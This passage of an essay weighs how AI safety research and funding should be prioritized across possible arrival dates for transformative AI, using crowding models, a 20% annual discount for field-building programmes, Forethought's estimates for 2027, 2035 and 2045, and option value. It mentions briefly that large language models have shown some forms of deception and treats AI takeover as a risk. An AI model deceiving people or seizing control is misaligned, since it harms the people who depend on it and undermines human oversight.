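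Uncertainty about future growth also weakens the first model's result. The value of an extra research-year depends on 1/T, so one should average 1/T over the possible totals, not T. Suppose the total will be 100 if arrival is early, and either 200 or 1,800, with equal probability, if it is late. Averaging T gives a late total of 1,000 and a crowding ratio of 10. Averaging 1/T gives 1/360 and a ratio of 3.6, which reduces the advantage of early-arrival work from 3.3 to 1.2. Cotton-Barratt mentions this point, but it isn't clear that the people who gave him quick estimates allowed for it.

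The choice of a logarithm matters just as much. If the chance of success rose with the square root of total work, ten times as much work would reduce the value of an extra research-year by a factor of 3.2 instead of 10, and the first model would give almost exactly 1.

The probabilities have changed most since 2015. A rough curve through Ord's current forecast gives a 57% chance of arrival within 20 years and a 26% chance in the following 50, a ratio of 2.2 instead of 0.22. With the other medians unchanged, the first model would give 33 and the second 6.6, so both would now favour work aimed at the next 20 years. But this doesn't favour fast projects over the researcher's theory, because a ten-year project also matures within the "soon" period. A cut-off of five or ten years would be more useful for her choice. In Ord's forecast, the ratio of the chance of arrival within five years to the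 chance of a later arrival or none is about 0.25, close to the 2015 ratio. The 2015 estimates of relevance and total work don't apply to such a short period.

The amount of work aimed at each period has probably changed too. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt suspected that people were neglecting early arrival because they hate looking silly. If AI has a 1% chance of arriving soon, someone who spends twenty years preparing for that will almost certainly seem to have wasted them. Ord now sees fear of regret as a reason people avoid *slow* projects, because so many expect AI soon. A commenter on *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, the forum version of Forethought's note, thought the community gave far too little priority to medium and late arrival. If early arrival had by now received three times as much work as late arrival, instead of a third as much, the second model would give 2.2/3,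 or 0.73, with Ord's probabilities, which would again favour late-arrival work.

### How crowding affects a slow project

Cotton-Barratt compares work aimed at different dates, whereas the researcher is comparing projects that take different amounts of time to produce results. A one-year project may help whether arrival is early or late. Her ten-year theory can help only if arrival is at least ten years away, and by then many other people's results will be ready too. Crowding therefore adds to the disadvantage of slower projects.

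The size of that addition is easy to calculate with a constant hazard h, if the field's total work grows at a constant rate g whatever the researcher does. The density of arrival at time t is proportional to exp(−ht), and the value of an extra unit of work at that time is proportional to exp(−gt). Multiplying the two and adding up over all dates after the lag L shows that a slow project keeps

exp(−(h + g)L)

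of the value it would have if it were ready at once. Crowding has the same effect on the comparison as raising the hazard by g.

If the median arrival date for AI is ten years away and total work grows by 10% a year, a theory that takes ten years to develop keeps 18% of its value, compared with 50% if only the risk of being too late is counted. It would have to be 5.4 times as good as a project that is ready at once to be worth as much, rather than twice as good.

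This is a severe penalty, but it applies only if other people's work can substitute for hers. A thousand new researchers who study faults in existing AI systems may not crowd a theory that nobody else is developing. The penalty also disappears in Cotton-Barratt's second model, if her project raises the field's total by a fixed percentage by training people or opening a new line of research. Its contribution then grows along with everyone else's, so it keeps the full 50%.

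### A 20% discount for each year of delay

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and helps others enter the field, published models it had commissioned to estimate the cost-effectiveness of programmes that draw people into safety research. The models apply a single yearly discount to later work. By default, research done a year from now counts for 20% less than research done today. The unit is a quality-adjusted research-year, defined as 2,000 hours of work by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant as making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them.

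The main reason is that new fields within machine learning often grow exponentially at first. One of three researchers in a new field can influence its direction far more than one of three hundred can later. The modelers thought it reasonable to imagine that interpretability would have 20% more researchers now if it had begun a year earlier. They also considered a 30% discount plausible.

Cotton-Barratt's second model converts a field's growth into a discount. If the field grows by 20% in a year, a research-year done next year will be a proportionally smaller addition, worth 1/1.2 as much as one done today. That is a discount of 17%, and a discount of 20% requires growth of 25%. This conversion holds only when early work causes later growth. In his first model, where the field grows regardless, a research-year done next year adds as much to the final total as one done today, provided it is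 equally relevant and ready in time.

This makes the 20% figure more suitable for someone founding a field than for someone joining an established one. A field also can't grow at that rate forever. At 20% a year, it takes about 25 years to go from 3 researchers to 300, and growth would probably slow sometime after that. A constant discount over a whole career is therefore too simple, even if it is about right for the first few years.

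The discount becomes large over several years. An American student about to start the third year of college might finish a doctorate in about eight years. At a discount of 20% a year, one research-year today is worth about 6 research-years then. Someone who thinks each year of waiting makes research 20% *more* valuable would trade a research-year today for just 0.23 of one in eight years. The two views differ by a factor of about 26 on the value of research done eight years from now.

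A serious argument for the opposite view is that the most useful safety research may need more advanced AI systems and better concepts than people have now. The modelers accepted that these would make later research more relevant. But they expected AGI to grow out of deep learning, probably out of large language models, which already showed some forms of deception. They therefore thought research on current systems would carry over to a significant extent, and that benchmarks would carry over even if the design of AI systems changed. They judged that the benefit of entering a growing field early was larger, so their 20% is a net figure that already takes some account of nearsightedness.

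### Students and professionals

The choice of discount affects whether a funder should support students, who will do most of their research years from now, or people who are already researchers. These are the models' estimates, in quality-adjusted research-years per million dollars:

| Programme | Participants | Before adjusting for time | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atlas Fellowship | High-school students | 340 | 4.7 |
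| Summer course | Undergraduates | 1,000 | 19 |
| University group | Undergraduate and doctoral students | 2,800 | 140 |
| Research stipends | Undergraduates | 18,000 | 340 |
| Prize competition | Professionals | 5,500 | 390 |
| Conference workshop | Professionals | 47,000 | 3,300 |
| Conference social event | Professionals | 394,000 | 29,000 |

The adjustment reduces the value of the professional programmes by a factor of about 14. For the student programmes, the factor ranges from 20 for the university group, some of whose members are already doing doctorates, to about 70 for the high-school fellowship. The 20% accounts for only part of the reduction, because the adjustment also allows for people being less productive early in their careers and for some of them leaving AI research.

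The stipends look more than three times as good as the prize competition before the adjustment and slightly worse after it. If the discount is low enough, the stipends become the best programme in the table. The discount hardly affects comparisons *within* the professional group, since all three programmes aim to immediately change what people work on.

These figures are more useful for showing the effect of the discount than for choosing a programme. Most of the inputs were quick guesses, and the Center warned against taking the numbers out of context. The conference social event cost only about $5,200, so nobody could spend a million dollars on it at the same rate of return. A reader who went through the code was surprised by the estimate that one such event would produce about half a research-year per attendee.

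### How much of the 20% can be arrival risk

A funder might mistake the 20% annual discount for a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, because a constant hazard rate also reduces the value of later work by a fixed percentage each year. If the discount came only from arrival risk, the hazard rate would be −ln(0.8), or 0.22 a year, and the median time to arrival would be ln 2/0.22, or 3.1 years. Counting from 2023, that means an even chance of transformative AI by 2026. The AI researchers who answered the 2023 survey gave a median of 2047. A 30% discount would imply a median of less than two years.

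Arrival risk therefore accounts for less than half of the 0.22. A median arrival time of 24 years, as in that survey, implies a constant hazard of about 0.03 per year, which leaves 0.19 to be explained by other factors. Even with a ten-year median, arrival risk would account for less than a third.

It is less clear whether the 20% includes any arrival risk. The stated justification is the growth of research fields, with a passing mention that earlier arrival dates would also raise the rate. Anyone using the figure has to decide whether it includes arrival risk before combining it with an arrival distribution. Over ten years, the 20% discount alone leaves 11% of a project's value, and multiplying by a 50% chance of being ready in time leaves 5%. But if the 20% already includes that risk, as an annual hazard of 0.069, this calculation counts it twice. The hazard should first be subtracted from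 the discount's continuous rate of 0.223. The remaining rate of 0.154 leaves 21% of the value after ten years, and multiplying by 50% gives 11%.

If she believes the 20% reflects only growth, both discounts apply, and 5% is correct. She should still not add a penalty for crowding, because the 20% already comes mainly from the advantage of entering a field while it is small.

### Forethought's case for later dates

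The crowding argument assumes that success is equally valuable, and that the researcher contributes the same labour, whatever the arrival date. Forethought questions both assumptions in a January 2026 note. With more time, the safety community can invest its money, train more people and learn more about what would help. Success may also lead to a better future at some arrival dates than at others.

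Two contributors to the note estimated how good the future would be if people avoided an AI takeover, on a scale from 0 (as bad as after a takeover) to 1 (the best achievable future). They multiplied their guesses for the chances of avoiding several other dangers, including a few people gaining control of nearly everything, a major war or pandemic, and leaders with bad values.

| Full automation of AI research by the end of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
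| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First contributor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Second contributor | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Both contributors preferred the 2035 scenario. They rated 2027 lower mainly because fast progress would make it easier for a small group to seize power, and 2045 lower mainly because authoritarian governments, especially China's, would probably have more influence over AI by then. In both sets of estimates, preventing a takeover is worth 1.5 to 2 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2045 one. Their estimates of how good the future would be in the 2027 scenario differed almost fivefold, but their ratios between dates, which are all that matter here, were fairly close.

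The ratios are still weak evidence. The first contributor called several inputs "illegible guesses", the second felt especially unsure of one, and both said they could easily have ranked 2027 first on another day. Before they began, they had expected the latest dates to look best, so the exercise did at least change their minds.

Crowding can outweigh differences of this size. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year. If total safety work grew at those rates from 2027, it would be 2.1 to 6 times as large by 2035. With logarithmic returns, an extra research-year would then have 2.1 to 6 times as much effect in the 2027 scenario, while success would be worth 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in the 2035 one. The note does not include the probability of each scenario, which also matters. For a researcher who thinks the 2035 scenario is twice as likely,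 work aimed at 2027 would be worth 0.7 to 2.3 times as much as work aimed at 2035, so the comparison could favour either date.

The top of that growth range looks high. According to *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, the number of people in the movement grew by 10% to 20% a year from 2015 to 2020, and committed money, excluding the FTX fortune, grew by 24% a year from 2015 to 2021. But the paper's totals for committed money, about $10 billion and $29.5 billion, imply growth of only 20% a year.

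### Why researchers and funders get different advice

Forethought advises experienced people who want to prevent a takeover, and who can start direct work immediately, to concentrate on the 2027 scenario. It expects talent to be the scarce resource if arrival is early, because there won't be time to train many newcomers. It advises funders to think more about dates around 2035, because they would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years, and slower progress might later let them pay for large amounts of human-level AI labour.

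Cotton-Barratt's models help explain the difference. A researcher can't save this year's labour, so if others join the field, her contribution becomes a smaller share of the total. A donor's money, however, can grow while she waits. If it grows as fast as the field does, her share stays the same, crowding gives her no reason to prefer early arrival, and the higher value of success in 2035 can determine her choice. The rule for when to wait therefore depends on whether her money will grow that fast.

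The advice changes again for work that aims to improve the future after people avoid a takeover, such as preventing AI-enabled coups or helping societies reason better. This work helps only if there is no takeover, which Forethought thinks is more likely when arrival is late. It therefore tentatively recommends that people doing such work focus on arrival dates like 2045. It doesn't know whether they could improve the future more if arrival is that late, because they might understand the problems better by then but would probably have less influence over the leading AI projects, especially if governments or Chinese companies ran them. Slow work on institutions may therefore deserve a smaller discount than slow work on alignment, even if both take ten years.

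### Starting with early arrival and changing course later

Another argument for prioritizing early arrival doesn't depend on estimates of crowding. If transformative AI comes early, people have to do the relevant work now, but if it comes late, they can do much of it later. Someone who prepares for an early arrival that doesn't happen can still turn to slower projects, whereas someone who wrongly prepares for a late arrival can't get the time back. The ability to change course has *option value*, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

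Suppose the researcher spends five years on fast projects and then begins her ten-year theory. On Ord's forecast, the theory's chance of being ready in time falls from about 57% to 47%, so she loses roughly a sixth of its value. On Kokotajlo's March forecast, the chance falls from about 27% to 19%, a loss of 30%. If she does the theory first, she gives up everything the fast projects could have achieved in the next ten years. Doing the fast projects first is better unless the theory is worth several times as much as they are.

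Forethought accepts part of this argument, noting that work aimed at early arrival also builds a research community that can move on to other problems if arrival is late. But it adds that some slow work can't be postponed without losing some of its value. This is true in general of work whose steps have to be done in order. Persuading high-school students to take up AI safety will do little for the 2027 scenario, but starting in 2032 may be too late for the 2035 one. Politicians often need to hold a local or junior office before they can win an important one, so a funder who waits until AI is close will find that the candidates she might have supported aren't in a position to run.

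Another difficulty is that the argument from option value may never stop applying. Under a constant hazard, the expected wait stays the same until arrival, so an argument strong enough to put off slow work in 2026 will be just as strong in 2031 and 2036. A community that followed it strictly would never begin a ten-year project, even though half of such projects would be ready in time if the median arrival were ten years away. So option value can justify giving early arrival the larger share of effort for now, but not all of it.

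Ord's division of labour, in which different people prepare for different dates, avoids some of the dilemma. *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, a short summary of the debate, recommends such a mixture and notes that later risks could be larger than early ones. People who already work at AI companies or in important government posts are well placed to help if arrival comes in two years. A student can do little in that case, so she should usually prepare for later dates even if her forecast is the same as theirs.
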